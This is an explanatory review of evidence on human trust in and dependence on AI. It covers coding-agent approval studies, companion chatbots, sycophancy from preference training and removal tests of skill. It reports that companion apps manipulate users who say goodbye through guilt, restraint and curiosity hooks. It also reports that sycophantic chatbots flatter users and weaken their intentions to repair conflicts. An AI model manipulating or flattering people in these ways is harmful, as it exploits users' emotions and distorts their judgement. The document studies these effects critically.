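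Anthropic interprets this as a change in method as users gain experience, from approving each action in advance, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but interruptions are an imprecise measure of checking. In a sample of 500,000, only 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study also covered people who had signed up within the previous five months, so anyone who reached 750 sessions was an unusually heavy user. Some of the difference may therefore come from heavy users being more likely to stay, rather than from people changing how they work with the agent.

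In *SWE-chat* (2026), a public dataset of real coding sessions, people objected to the result after about 46% of their prompts. The rate was about the same among people who left all the coding to the agent. It doesn't measure overreliance, however, because it leaves out the faults people missed.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) comes closer to measuring those. The company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request for permission displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

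This is clearly overreliance, but the size of the effect is less certain. Anthropic published the result to support an automated check that replaces most requests for approval. The testers also worked in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs, and a developer protecting her own database might read more carefully. The fall within sessions could partly reflect which testers had long sessions, although fatigue is an obvious explanation.

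### Calibrated trust or complacency

A programmer who approves more of a coding agent's requests and checks them less may have learned that the agent is reliable, or she may have stopped paying attention. We can't tell which from her approval rate. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, but if 97% of requests are safe, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%.

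Researchers can separate the two explanations by planting errors, because they then know which requests deserve refusal. Someone with calibrated trust should refuse dangerous commands far more often than ordinary ones. Claude Code users refuse about 3% of all requests, and the testers refused about 5% of dangerous ones late in their sessions. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different people, but a reviewer with those rates would do barely better than one who refused at random.

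The evidence is mixed on whether people keep checking the tasks where the agent often fails. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, which suggests that they save their attention for decisions about direction. But in data from its service for software developers, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on complex ones. Reviewing every step of a long task is impractical, so the gap may reflect how hard checking is more than how much people trust the agent.

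If users delegate more because they are skilled, they should also get better results. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in sessions where the user seemed expert in the task, each prompt led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for novices. Expert sessions also ended in verified success more than twice as often, which is consistent with calibrated trust. However, a model rated the users' expertise from the transcripts, and one of its cues was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that went well could therefore make its user look more expert. The ratings also covered expertise in the task, whereas complacency might come from experience with the tool.

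*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers who use coding agents. Those who found monitoring more demanding agreed more strongly that they approved code they did not fully understand. A correlation between two survey answers can't establish a cause, but it suggests that some people may approve code without understanding it because proper checking is too much work, even though they don't trust the agent. Better information about the agent's reliability would not help them.

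The most informative study would follow the same people for months, plant occasional harmless errors in their work and record whether they check more after a failure or a change of model. Users with calibrated trust would check more after both, unlike complacent users.

### Rejecting good advice

People also lose accuracy by trusting an AI too little. In Zonca and colleagues' experiment, the machine's estimates were more accurate than every participant's. Yet people moved only 26% of the way towards a computer's estimates and 35% towards a robot's, when moving at least halfway would usually have been better. On average, they rated their own accuracy above the machine's. In *Dynamic modulation of social influence by indirect reciprocity*, 36 people who knew that their partner was an algorithm moved 28% of the way on average, and only one gave its estimates more weight than her own.

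Nobody in these experiments had learned how accurate the machine was, so some caution was reasonable. That caution is harder to justify once a good record is available. Suppose the tenant's assistant is 98% accurate, but an early mistake has made her check everything. If each check takes a minute, she spends 100 minutes checking 100 answers to avoid losing 40 minutes to two errors.

Distrust can sustain itself much as overreliance does, because users don't see the errors they accept without checking or learn that the advice they ignored was good. If the tenant goes back to writing her own letters after one bad draft, she won't find out that the next twenty would have been fine. A remedy that only makes people more suspicious would therefore replace overreliance with distrust.

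### Remedies and their costs

One common proposal is to have people decide for themselves before they see the AI's answer. Glickman and Sharot's participants did this on every trial, and their judgement still drifted. Deciding first may have slowed the drift, but the experiment had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer first. Participants in the two studies of advice-taking also answered first, and they stayed too close to their own estimates. Because the method requires people to do the whole task before they get any help, it makes most sense for a few important judgements, such as whether to accept a settlement.

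Random checks take less time and give an unbiased estimate of the error rate if the user divides the errors she finds by the number of answers she checked. But with an assistant that is 90% accurate, 20 random checks have a 12% chance of finding no errors. With 50 checks, the chance falls to about 0.5%, but checking would take the tenant 50 minutes. She would have to repeat some of this work whenever the company changed the model.

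If an AI states how confident it is, the tenant could spend those minutes on the answers most likely to be wrong. In an invented case, the assistant marks 20 of its 100 answers as doubtful, and these contain 8 of the 10 errors. Checking all 20 takes as long as the tenant's random checks but finds 8 errors instead of 2, which saves her another 120 minutes. If the marks were unrelated to accuracy, she would find only 2 errors and wrongly believe the other 80 answers were safe. She therefore also needs to check a few of the confident answers at random.

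Coding agents express doubt by stopping to ask the user questions. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests that its doubts are somewhat related to difficulty. The company cautions that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. Each question also takes up the user's time, even when it is needed.

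Since August 2026, a second program, rather than the user, has checked individual actions by default in new Claude Code sessions on most subscriptions. In Anthropic's study, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers had caught 6 of the 116 it let through, so having a person approve every command as well would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%. In a separate test against deliberate attacks, an improved version of the program missed 7%. Users now have less reason to look at individual commands, so a dangerous one that gets past the program may not be checked again. When the program blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This resembles the trusting strategy's return to tit-for-tat, except that the decision goes to a person, and people did worse than the program in the study.

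After an error, the user has to decide how much trust to restore and how quickly. Suppose the tenant thinks it equally likely that her assistant is 98% or 90% accurate. An error is five times as likely from the worse assistant, so one error raises the probability that she has the worse assistant from 50% to 83%. Each correct answer is only about 1.09 times as likely from the better assistant (0.98/0.90). She therefore has to check 19 answers and find them all correct to return to even odds. If she checks one answer in five, that takes about 95 answers.

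By this standard, it is hasty to abandon the assistant after one mistake or to forgive it after two or three good letters. Reading an apology takes much less effort than doing 19 checks, but it doesn't help her judge how likely the next letter is to be wrong. A correction to the faulty rule would help her judge that, and she could confirm the correction with one well-chosen question.

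## Social reciprocity and emotional dependence on chatbots

An apology may give the tenant little information about the next letter, but it can still change how she feels about the assistant. Suppose she loses her dispute, moves to a town where she knows nobody and installs a companion app, a chatbot sold as a friend or partner. On the first evening, it writes that it was nervous about meeting her. She replies that she finds new people difficult too, and it praises her honesty. Some weeks later, it writes that it missed her while she was out. She starts logging in before bed so that it won't have to wait, and on evenings when she would rather read, she feels she is letting someone down by closing the app.

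This is the same loop of action and response, with confidences and attention instead of points. It could comfort her and also make it harder for her to stop. Researchers have mostly studied its steps separately, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### Exchanged confidences

Moon (2000), in *Intimate Exchanges*, studied how a computer can get consumers to reveal intimate information. In her first experiment, two factors affected whether people did so: reciprocity, where the computer offers information about itself, and the sequence of the exchange. Her second experiment found evidence that such exchanges can affect how people behave in later interactions.

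Politeness towards desktop computers seems to have faded as people got used to them, and the same could have happened to this effect. But a chatbot can respond to a personal disclosure with a relevant one of its own, which no desktop program could do in 2000. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk with a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They varied how much it behaved like a friend, which included telling users about itself. Participants rated their comfort in sharing personal information at 68 out of 100 on average, and the friendlier versions raised this by only 2.5 points. People were apparently willing to confide in the chatbot even when it told them little about itself.

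### Caring for a chatbot's needs

The sense of owing a chatbot something is clearest in users' own accounts. In *Too human and not human enough*, Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022) analysed 582 posts written between 2017 and 2021 on a Reddit forum for users of the companion app Replika. Users often reported that Replika told them it was lonely and had missed them. One user felt guilty about not chatting enough and imagined Replika waiting by the phone. Another wrote that Replika "began to cry" when told of the plan to delete it. This user deleted it anyway, then asked the forum how to deal with the guilt.

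Replika users adopted what they saw as the chatbot's point of view and weighed its needs against their own, which Laestadius and colleagues call role-taking. Heavy phone users may find it hard to put their phones down, but they don't worry that the phone will suffer if they do. Laestadius and colleagues argue that role-taking makes emotional dependence on a companion chatbot different from dependence on social media, and closer to an unhealthy relationship with a person.

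Role-taking can also reinforce itself. Users described Replika as mirroring what they wrote, so someone with depression could receive gloomy replies and conclude that she had made it ill. One user felt "extreme guilt" for having raised a depressed Replika, but couldn't delete it because it was their best friend.

These posts can't show how common such feelings are, because the researchers searched for words related to mental health and would have missed contented users who never mentioned it. People who post on a forum are also probably more attached than those who don't. Even in this sample, 144 posts described good experiences and 218 described bad ones, and some described both. Several users who had been suicidal credited Replika with helping them, and lonely users generally said they had been lonely before they installed it.

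The guilt among Replika's users is still striking, because people in Karpus and colleagues' economic games felt little guilt when they exploited an AI. Those players interacted with an AI only once and received no messages from it, whereas Replika's users had talked with theirs for weeks or months and had read that it suffered in their absence. Either difference might create a sense of obligation. People who wanted a companion in the first place might also be more likely to feel obliged to one.

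Monti (2026) attributes the obligation to deception, because such systems lead people to believe that a machine can reciprocate and deserves reciprocity, when neither is true. A companion can respond in kind, but on this view a user's absence can't hurt it. Many Replika users knew they were talking to a program, though. One said both that "she's not real" and that they loved each other, and would have learned nothing new from an on-screen notice that the companion is an AI.

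### When users say goodbye

If users feel that leaving is unkind, a companion app can keep them longer by encouraging that feeling. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports that, across three collections of real chatbot conversations, users said goodbye in between 11.5% and 23.2% of them. The share rose above half in very long conversations, so the most engaged users are the most likely to announce that they are leaving.

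The researchers then audited six companion apps, collecting 200 replies to farewells from each. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the companion before saying goodbye. Two coders read each reply and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics:

- Premature exit: the reply suggests that the user is leaving too soon.
- Emotional neglect: it implies that leaving will hurt the chatbot.
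- Pressure to respond: it presses the user with questions.
- Fear of missing out: it hints at something the user will get by staying.
- Restraint: it describes physically holding the user back, or implies that she needs permission to go.
- Ignoring the farewell: it carries on as if she had not said goodbye.

At least one tactic appeared in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai, an average of 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none, so a companion app can do without them. De Freitas and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that the makers' aims influence what an app does. That is plausible, since the other five earn more when people stay, but the replies alone don't prove that anyone planned the tactics. A model could have picked up clingy goodbyes from romantic fiction, and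 the company could have left them in.

The researchers had 1,161 Americans chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot responded with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

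| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Time stayed afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
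| Emotional neglect | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics. The sixth tactic, ignoring the farewell, made up 3% and was not part of the experiments.)

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, sounds larger than it is because people who got the neutral goodbye wrote almost nothing more. In the most effective reply, which kept people for an extra 82 seconds, the companion said it wanted to tell the user one more thing before they left. Almost anyone would answer such a message, and everyone in this group whose conversation the researchers read responded with curiosity. A neutral goodbye closes the conversation, so part of the difference comes from comparing a finished exchange with an unfinished one.

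Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed. Curiosity accounted for the effect of the "one more thing" message, while anger led people to send more messages after all the tactics, often to object. But in a sample of 250 conversations that continued after the farewell, 42.8% of people replied politely, even though most repeated that they were leaving. After the message "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!", over half were polite. One person who had already said goodbye told the chatbot to take care of itself. This politeness is a weak form of reciprocity that doesn't require attachment. The guilt among Replika's users may take longer to develop, and 15 minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot is a poor test of it. Another of the researchers' experiments found no difference in how long people stayed after 5-minute and 15-minute conversations, but it tested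 only the appeal to curiosity.

The tactics that sounded needy or threatening caused most of the backlash. Restraint and emotional neglect made people more inclined to quit, warn others and hold the company legally responsible. The "one more thing" message kept people longest and did not differ significantly from the neutral reply on any of these measures, although people rated it as more manipulative. A company that removed only the messages its customers complained about would therefore keep the one that best prolonged conversations.

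### Four weeks with a friendly or a formal chatbot

Staying an extra minute is not dependence. Whether a chatbot's friendly manner leads to attachment over weeks is a question for longer trials, and Kirk and colleagues ran the most detailed one. They started from Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. While such a model processes text, it represents it internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a "steering vector", a direction in those numbers along which replies become more like a friend's, and added some multiple of it:

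adjusted state = original state + λ × steering vector.

The chatbot had five versions, each with a different value of λ. At λ = 1 it was warmest, joking and claiming to have feelings. At λ = 0 it was the ordinary model, and at λ = −1 it was cold and formal. Random assignment determined which version each participant used for the whole month, whether they discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot had access to their earlier conversations. Each conversation lasted 5 to 10 minutes.

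The table compares the two friendly versions with the two formal ones. All the measures run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Friendly minus formal |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Relying on it, for example by acting on its advice | +2.7 |
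| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Because people did not choose their version of the chatbot, we can attribute these differences to its manner. The differences are modest, and they did not keep growing as λ increased. Most peaked at λ = 0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.3, fairly close to the peak.

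Participants grew more attached to the chatbot even as friendliness lost some of its appeal. They found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the formal ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, partly because they had come to find the formal ones more engaging. Sadness at parting rose in every group over the month, slightly more with the friendly versions. At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend time saying goodbye to the chatbot, with no significant difference between the friendly and formal versions.

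None of it measurably improved people's emotional or social health. Emotional health differed by 0.00 standard deviations between the friendly and formal versions (95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05), and the difference in social health was also too small to distinguish from zero. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. They also relied on the chatbot 8.6 points more, about three times the effect of its friendly manner on reliance.

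Kirk and colleagues looked for early signs of dependence by comparing "liking" with "wanting". They placed participants in a dependency profile if their sadness at parting from the chatbot grew over the month while their enjoyment fell, and 23% fit this profile. They estimate that using a friendly chatbot instead of a formal one raised this share by about 4 percentage points, or one additional person for every 23 users. They estimate that discussing personal topics with a friendly chatbot, rather than politics with a formal one, raised it by about 9 points, or one additional person for every 11 users.

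The name of this profile is too strong. A person can fit it even if her sadness starts out slight and rises only a little. Sadness also rose mainly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose the chatbot, so the rise may have been a reaction to the ending. And because enjoyment fell with the friendly versions and rose with the formal ones, a friendly version could put more people in the profile without making anyone want the chatbot more. The greater intention to seek AI companionship is better evidence that the chatbot's manner created demand, although it is also self-reported.

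### Assigned chatbots and voluntary heavy use

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, ran a four-week randomised trial with 981 people and over 300,000 messages. They assigned each person a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and conversations that were open-ended, personal or impersonal. They measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, and detected no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of the four. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

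The study randomised the kind of chatbot but let people choose how long to use it, so this result doesn't prove that heavy use does harm. A lonely person has more reason to open the app, and someone having a bad month may chat more and feel worse at the end because of the month. People who trusted the chatbot more and felt more drawn to it were also more dependent on it, but the attraction could be a cause or a result of the dependence.

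All the assigned groups used a chatbot, so the lack of an effect means only that the version made no detectable difference. We can't conclude that chatbots are harmless, because we don't know how these people would have fared without one.

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran a trial of this kind with close to 1,000 people over 28 days, reported in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. The two teams share many members. Phang and colleagues also ran an automated search for emotional cues in over 3 million ordinary ChatGPT conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. A small number of people produced a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. In the trial, the effect of voice conversations on well-being depended on how people felt at the start and how much they used the chatbot in total.

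Because of this concentration, any average in these trials could hide serious declines in a few users. Suppose a friendly chatbot lowered the emotional health of one user in 50 by one standard deviation, a serious decline, and did not affect the others. The average would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations, well inside Kirk and colleagues' confidence interval. Their participants also spent only about 100 to 200 minutes with the chatbot over the month, which some companion users may exceed in a few days.

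An experiment that randomly limited how long people could use a companion chatbot would separate the effects of use from people's reasons for using it. Kirk and colleagues compared a month of daily use with a single conversation and found that people were twice as likely to say a final goodbye after the month. But they ran these as two separate trials and did not randomly assign people between them, so the comparison is only suggestive.

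### Relief from loneliness

Many users say their companions are good for them. In *Chatbots as social companions* (2023), regular users reported that the relationship benefited their social health, while people who didn't use companions expected it to be harmful. PsyPost describes a study in which interaction with Replika eased loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier research with the same result, and attribute the effect to users feeling heard. Self-reports are a reasonable way to measure loneliness, but current users are a biased sample because people who got nothing from a companion have probably stopped using it.

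A trial by Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), whose abstract appears in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, had a less favourable result. They accept that brief conversations with a chatbot bring immediate benefits, and tested whether daily use reduces loneliness over time. Fortune (2026) reports that loneliness fell among first-year college students paired with a random human peer, but not among those who texted every day with a chatbot designed as an "ideal friend".

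The findings are compatible if a chatbot relieves loneliness for an evening but leaves its causes in place. Kirk and colleagues found a similar pattern in mood. The friendly versions lifted mood about 2.5 points more per conversation than the formal ones, but the lift shrank over the month and there was no lasting benefit. The human peer may have helped because a fellow student can become a friend, or because she chose to answer when she could have ignored the message. But for people who have no such peer, the choice is between a chatbot and nothing, and comparing a chatbot with a peer doesn't show which of those is better.

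In a longer study reported by 404 Media, the same laboratory surveyed more than 2,000 people every quarter for a year and found that those who used chatbots more were lonelier. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers analysed conversations from over 1,000 Character.AI users and found poor well-being among people with few friends who used it for companionship. These links can't show that chatbots caused the loneliness, despite the PhillyVoice headline, because lonely people may use chatbots more.

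### How training on approval rewards agreement

A chatbot can become agreeable without anyone asking for it. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's preferences, in three steps:

1. People see two replies to the same message and choose the better one.
2. A second program, called a reward model, learns to give each reply a score that predicts these choices.
3. The developers adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

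In the usual formula, if one reply scores d points more than another, the probability that people prefer it is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). If people choose the reply that agrees with the user 60% of the time when two replies are otherwise equally good, the reward model will score agreement about 0.41 points higher. In theory, training multiplies the odds of an agreeing reply by e^(d/k), where k is the strength of the penalty. A chatbot that agreed half the time before training would then agree about 98% of the time if k is 0.1, and about 69% of the time if the penalty is stronger, at k = 0.5.

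These numbers are invented, and real training only approximates the formula. Accuracy also earns points, and these can outweigh the points for agreement when people can recognise an error. But the example shows how a mild preference can turn into near-constant behaviour, much as Glickman and Sharot's classifier exaggerated the slight bias in its training data.

Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually collect preferences in single conversations, when a friendly manner is most appealing. Training on these first impressions would therefore favour a friendliness that people in their trial valued much less a month later.

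A chatbot's agreement can also affect how users treat other people. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who received advice about a conflict from a sycophantic model were less willing to take steps to repair it than people who received advice from a less flattering one. An exploratory analysis suggests this is because the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective. In two studies, participants also rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and said they were more likely to use it again.

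If the tenant quarrels with her sister and her companion tells her she was right, she may put off calling her sister and go back to the companion, which still agrees with her. Her rating and her continued use both count as approval, while her sister gives no feedback. The study measured intentions, so it doesn't show that people actually left conflicts unresolved or found the model hard to give up. Despite the paper's title, wanting to use a model again is much weaker than dependence. But that preference would still give a company guided by ratings and return visits good reason to keep the version that gives worse advice, because that version would do better on both measures.

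### When a company changes or withdraws a companion

Reactions to changes in Replika show how attached some users were to their chatbots. Laestadius and colleagues found more distraught posts after every major update. One user had thought that even their Replika hated them, and was relieved to learn from the forum that new software was the cause. The greatest disruption came in late 2020, when many features that had been free began to require a subscription. Some users who couldn't afford it described losing a friend or partner, and a few mentioned self-harm. They blamed the company and saw their Replikas as fellow victims, so their attachment survived even a reminder that a business controlled the chatbot.

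OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, a general assistant, when it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, and restored it for paying users within days after many people protested. Some wrote that they had lost a friend. OpenAI chose the date, so users did not lose the model because of anything in their own lives, which makes the protests better evidence of dependence. But the protests show only the users who cared enough to complain, and nobody had measured how they felt before they began using GPT-4o. Many also had practical reasons to object, since they had built their work around how the old model responded and had no warning. A better test would compare people who lost a friendly model with people who lost an equally capable but formal one, and follow both groups long enough to distinguish brief annoyance from lasting distress.

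## What remains when the AI is taken away

The protests over GPT-4o could not show whether its users were worse off than before they first tried it. Researchers can find this out when they plan the removal themselves, because they choose what to measure and when.

### The removal test

A person's performance with an AI can't show whether she depends on it. To find out, researchers have to do three things:

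1. Measure what she can do without the AI.
2. Let her use it for a while.
3. Take it away and measure again.

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, writes K₀ for the first measurement and K₁ for the last. The change in her own ability is then

ΔK = K₁ − K₀.

In an invented example, a tenant's letters score 60 out of 100 before she has an AI assistant, 90 with it, and 55 when she has to write without it a year later. Her score with the assistant doesn't show how well she can write alone. Her neighbour also started at 60, wrote his own letters all year and now scores 70. The tenant has lost 5 points, which is a sign of dependence, and has also missed the 10 points that a year of practice might have given her. Researchers need a baseline to detect the loss and a comparison group to detect the missed learning. Many experiments have the comparison group but no baseline,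 so they can show that AI users learned less but not that they got worse.

Records of ordinary AI use rarely include the third step. Fan describes an exception, in which Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve. Their results improved when nobody supervised them and got worse when someone did. Anyone who looked only at the unsupervised results would have thought the students were learning more.

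Testing people without the AI is useful, even if it may seem unfair to those who expect to keep using it, because people need some skill of their own to notice when the AI is wrong. If the tenant can no longer draft a letter, she may also miss an error in one that the assistant drafts.

The same test can show whether an AI has changed how people treat each other. Carryover is a change that persists after the AI is taken away or spreads to dealings with other people.

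### Taking turns on a single road

Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, studied machines that come between two people who might otherwise do each other favours. In the experiment, 150 pairs of people drove small robot cars over the internet, watching through onboard cameras. Each pair played ten rounds, with the two cars starting at opposite ends of one road. A driver's bonus began at $1.50 and shrank until she reached the far end. She got nothing if she crashed or took longer than 30 seconds. Swerving off the road avoided a crash but cut her speed by 75%.

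Let b be what a driver earns with the road to herself, and c what she loses by swerving. With b = 10 and c = 4, which are invented values, she earns:

| | Other driver goes straight | Other driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **She goes straight** | 0 (crash) | b = 10 |
| **She swerves** | b − c = 6 | b − c = 6 |

This is the game of Chicken. A driver who expects the other to go straight does better by swerving. Over several rounds, a pair does best by taking turns swerving, which earns each driver b − c/2 = 8 on average, compared with 6 if both always swerve.

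Automatic steering changes the first cell of the table. If neither driver gives way, both cars swerve automatically at the last moment, and each driver earns b − c*, where c* is the cost of the automatic swerve. If c* is 3, each gets 7. Going straight then earns a driver more whatever the other does (7 or 10 instead of 6), yet both would earn more by taking turns. This is why Shirado and colleagues say that automatic steering turns Chicken into a prisoner's dilemma. But the dilemma exists only if c* is more than half of c. If c* is 1, two drivers who always go straight get 9 each, and taking turns would lower their earnings.

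Automatic braking stops a car once when it gets close to an obstacle. This gives the drivers more time, but they still have to decide who gives way. Another group had both systems, but its automatic swerve was so slow that c* was higher than c, which made turn-taking worthwhile again. Half of the pairs in each group could send two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" The main experiment had 15 pairs in each of these eight combinations, and the other 30 pairs took part in a test of switching the steering on or off.

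| Assistance | Turn-taking without messages | Turn-taking with messages | How often drivers who could send a message did |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% | 42.3% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% | 27.7% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% | 15.3% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% | 17.7% |

Without assistance or messages, one driver gave way to the other in 34.6% of rounds, but the other rarely returned the favour. Messages made drivers much more likely to return it. With automatic braking, the share of rounds in which one driver gave way rose to 48.6%, while with automatic steering it fell to 4.7%. The slightly higher rate of turn-taking with braking was not significant, so we can say that braking preserved reciprocity but not that it increased it.

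Drivers with automatic steering reached the goal about 2.5 seconds sooner than those without assistance. They also earned more than any other group, and even more than the pairs who managed to take turns. This suggests that c* was less than half of c in practice. If so, these drivers lost no money by failing to cooperate and had little reason to try. They may have been less satisfied with their partners, though, because people were more satisfied with a partner who had given way to them, while earning more made them more satisfied only with themselves.

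Payoffs explain less about the group with both systems. Turn-taking would have benefited drivers there, and they often gave way by hand without waiting for the automatic swerve. Yet being able to send messages did not increase turn-taking, probably because drivers seldom sent any. Shirado and colleagues suggest that automatic steering stops people from seeing the road as a problem they share. However, the incentives were not quite the same as in manual driving. With c* at 5, a driver who expects the other to go straight gains only 1 point by swerving, compared with 6 when the alternative is a crash.

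### After the steering is switched off

In the switching test, 15 pairs drove manually for five rounds, then used automatic steering for five, while another 15 did the reverse. All the drivers could send messages, and the researchers told them about the change. When the steering came on, drivers gave way far less often than the researchers projected from the pairs that stayed manual (P < 0.001). When it went off, drivers did not give way significantly more often than expected had it stayed on (P = 0.826). Their speed and use of messages did not change significantly either.

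Shirado and colleagues conclude that the effect of automatic steering outlasts the system, and that recovery may take effort and time. With only 15 pairs and five rounds, they could easily have missed a small improvement. But these pairs are unlikely to have merely needed time to learn the manual game, because drivers in the main experiment showed no sign of gradually changing their behaviour over the rounds. One plausible explanation is habit. Another is that each driver had spent five rounds watching the other drive straight at her and expected more of the same. Researchers could test between these explanations by giving each driver a new partner when the automatic steering is turned off. If she started giving way again, the cause would have been her expectations of the old partner.

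In *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) tested whether people behave differently when the cars are real by comparing robot cars with identical-looking virtual ones in 120 pairs. Without automatic steering, messages raised turn-taking from 4.7% to 24.7% with real cars, but only from 15.3% to 17.3% with virtual ones. With automatic steering, nobody took turns in any condition. The real-car figures are so close to those in the 2023 paper that the two papers may share some sessions, so the virtual cars are safer evidence that the result repeats.

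Drivers' comments fit the idea that those with automatic steering had stopped thinking of the road as shared. One of them "wasn't really concerned about the other driver". Drivers without it often wrote about their pair as "we".

### Learning with an AI and performing without it

Researchers have used the removal test more often on skills than on cooperation. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, it ran at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students and four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some students practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints without revealing the answer, and some without AI. All then took an exam without AI.

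Students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI but scored 17% lower on the exam. Those with the hints solved 127% more practice problems, and KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that they did no better or worse on the exam than students without AI. Because students were randomly assigned to a version, the difference in design is a good explanation for the difference in results. The hints seem to have prevented the harm, but the gains in practice did not carry over to the exam.

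The students with the ordinary chatbot had learned less than those without it, but they had probably not become worse at mathematics than before, because the exam covered material they were still learning. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a similar result among software engineers learning a programming library that was new to them. Anthropic reports that those who worked with AI averaged 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those who wrote the code by hand, and did not finish significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill a programmer needs to check an AI's code.

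### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people also stop trying. Participants solved fraction problems with or without OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model already had the solutions, so participants could get one just by typing "answer?". After 10 to 15 minutes the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more problems, which they could skip without penalty.

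In the first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57% of these problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%. But the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and people with the AI could meet that requirement by copying its answers. The rule removed 6 of 191 people from the AI group and 43 of 163 from the control group, which left the control group with a larger share of able people.

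The second experiment corrected this by testing everyone before anyone used the AI. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6, with 71% correct in the AI group and 77% in the control group. The AI group skipped 10% of problems and the control group 7%, a difference that was no longer significant. The loss of unaided performance therefore seems real but fairly small, and the evidence that AI made people give up is weaker than the paper's title implies. The pretest also provides a baseline, which most studies lack. From the pretest to the final test, the average share of problems solved fell by about 4 points among all 308 people with access to the AI and rose by 1 point in the control group.

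Most of the decline occurred among the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints or clarifications. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this difference does not by itself show that hints protect people. The 37 participants who said they had not used the AI solved 89%, well above the control group, although neither group had any help. Something other than AI use must explain that gap, such as how much they liked fractions, and it could also explain part of the difference between those who asked for hints and those who asked for answers.

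Participants were paid whether or not they answered correctly, so they lost nothing by giving up after the AI was taken away. A student facing an exam, or a tenant facing eviction, has more reason to persist. Liu and colleagues also measured people right after the removal, when annoyance would be strongest, so their results don't show whether the effect would last until the next day.

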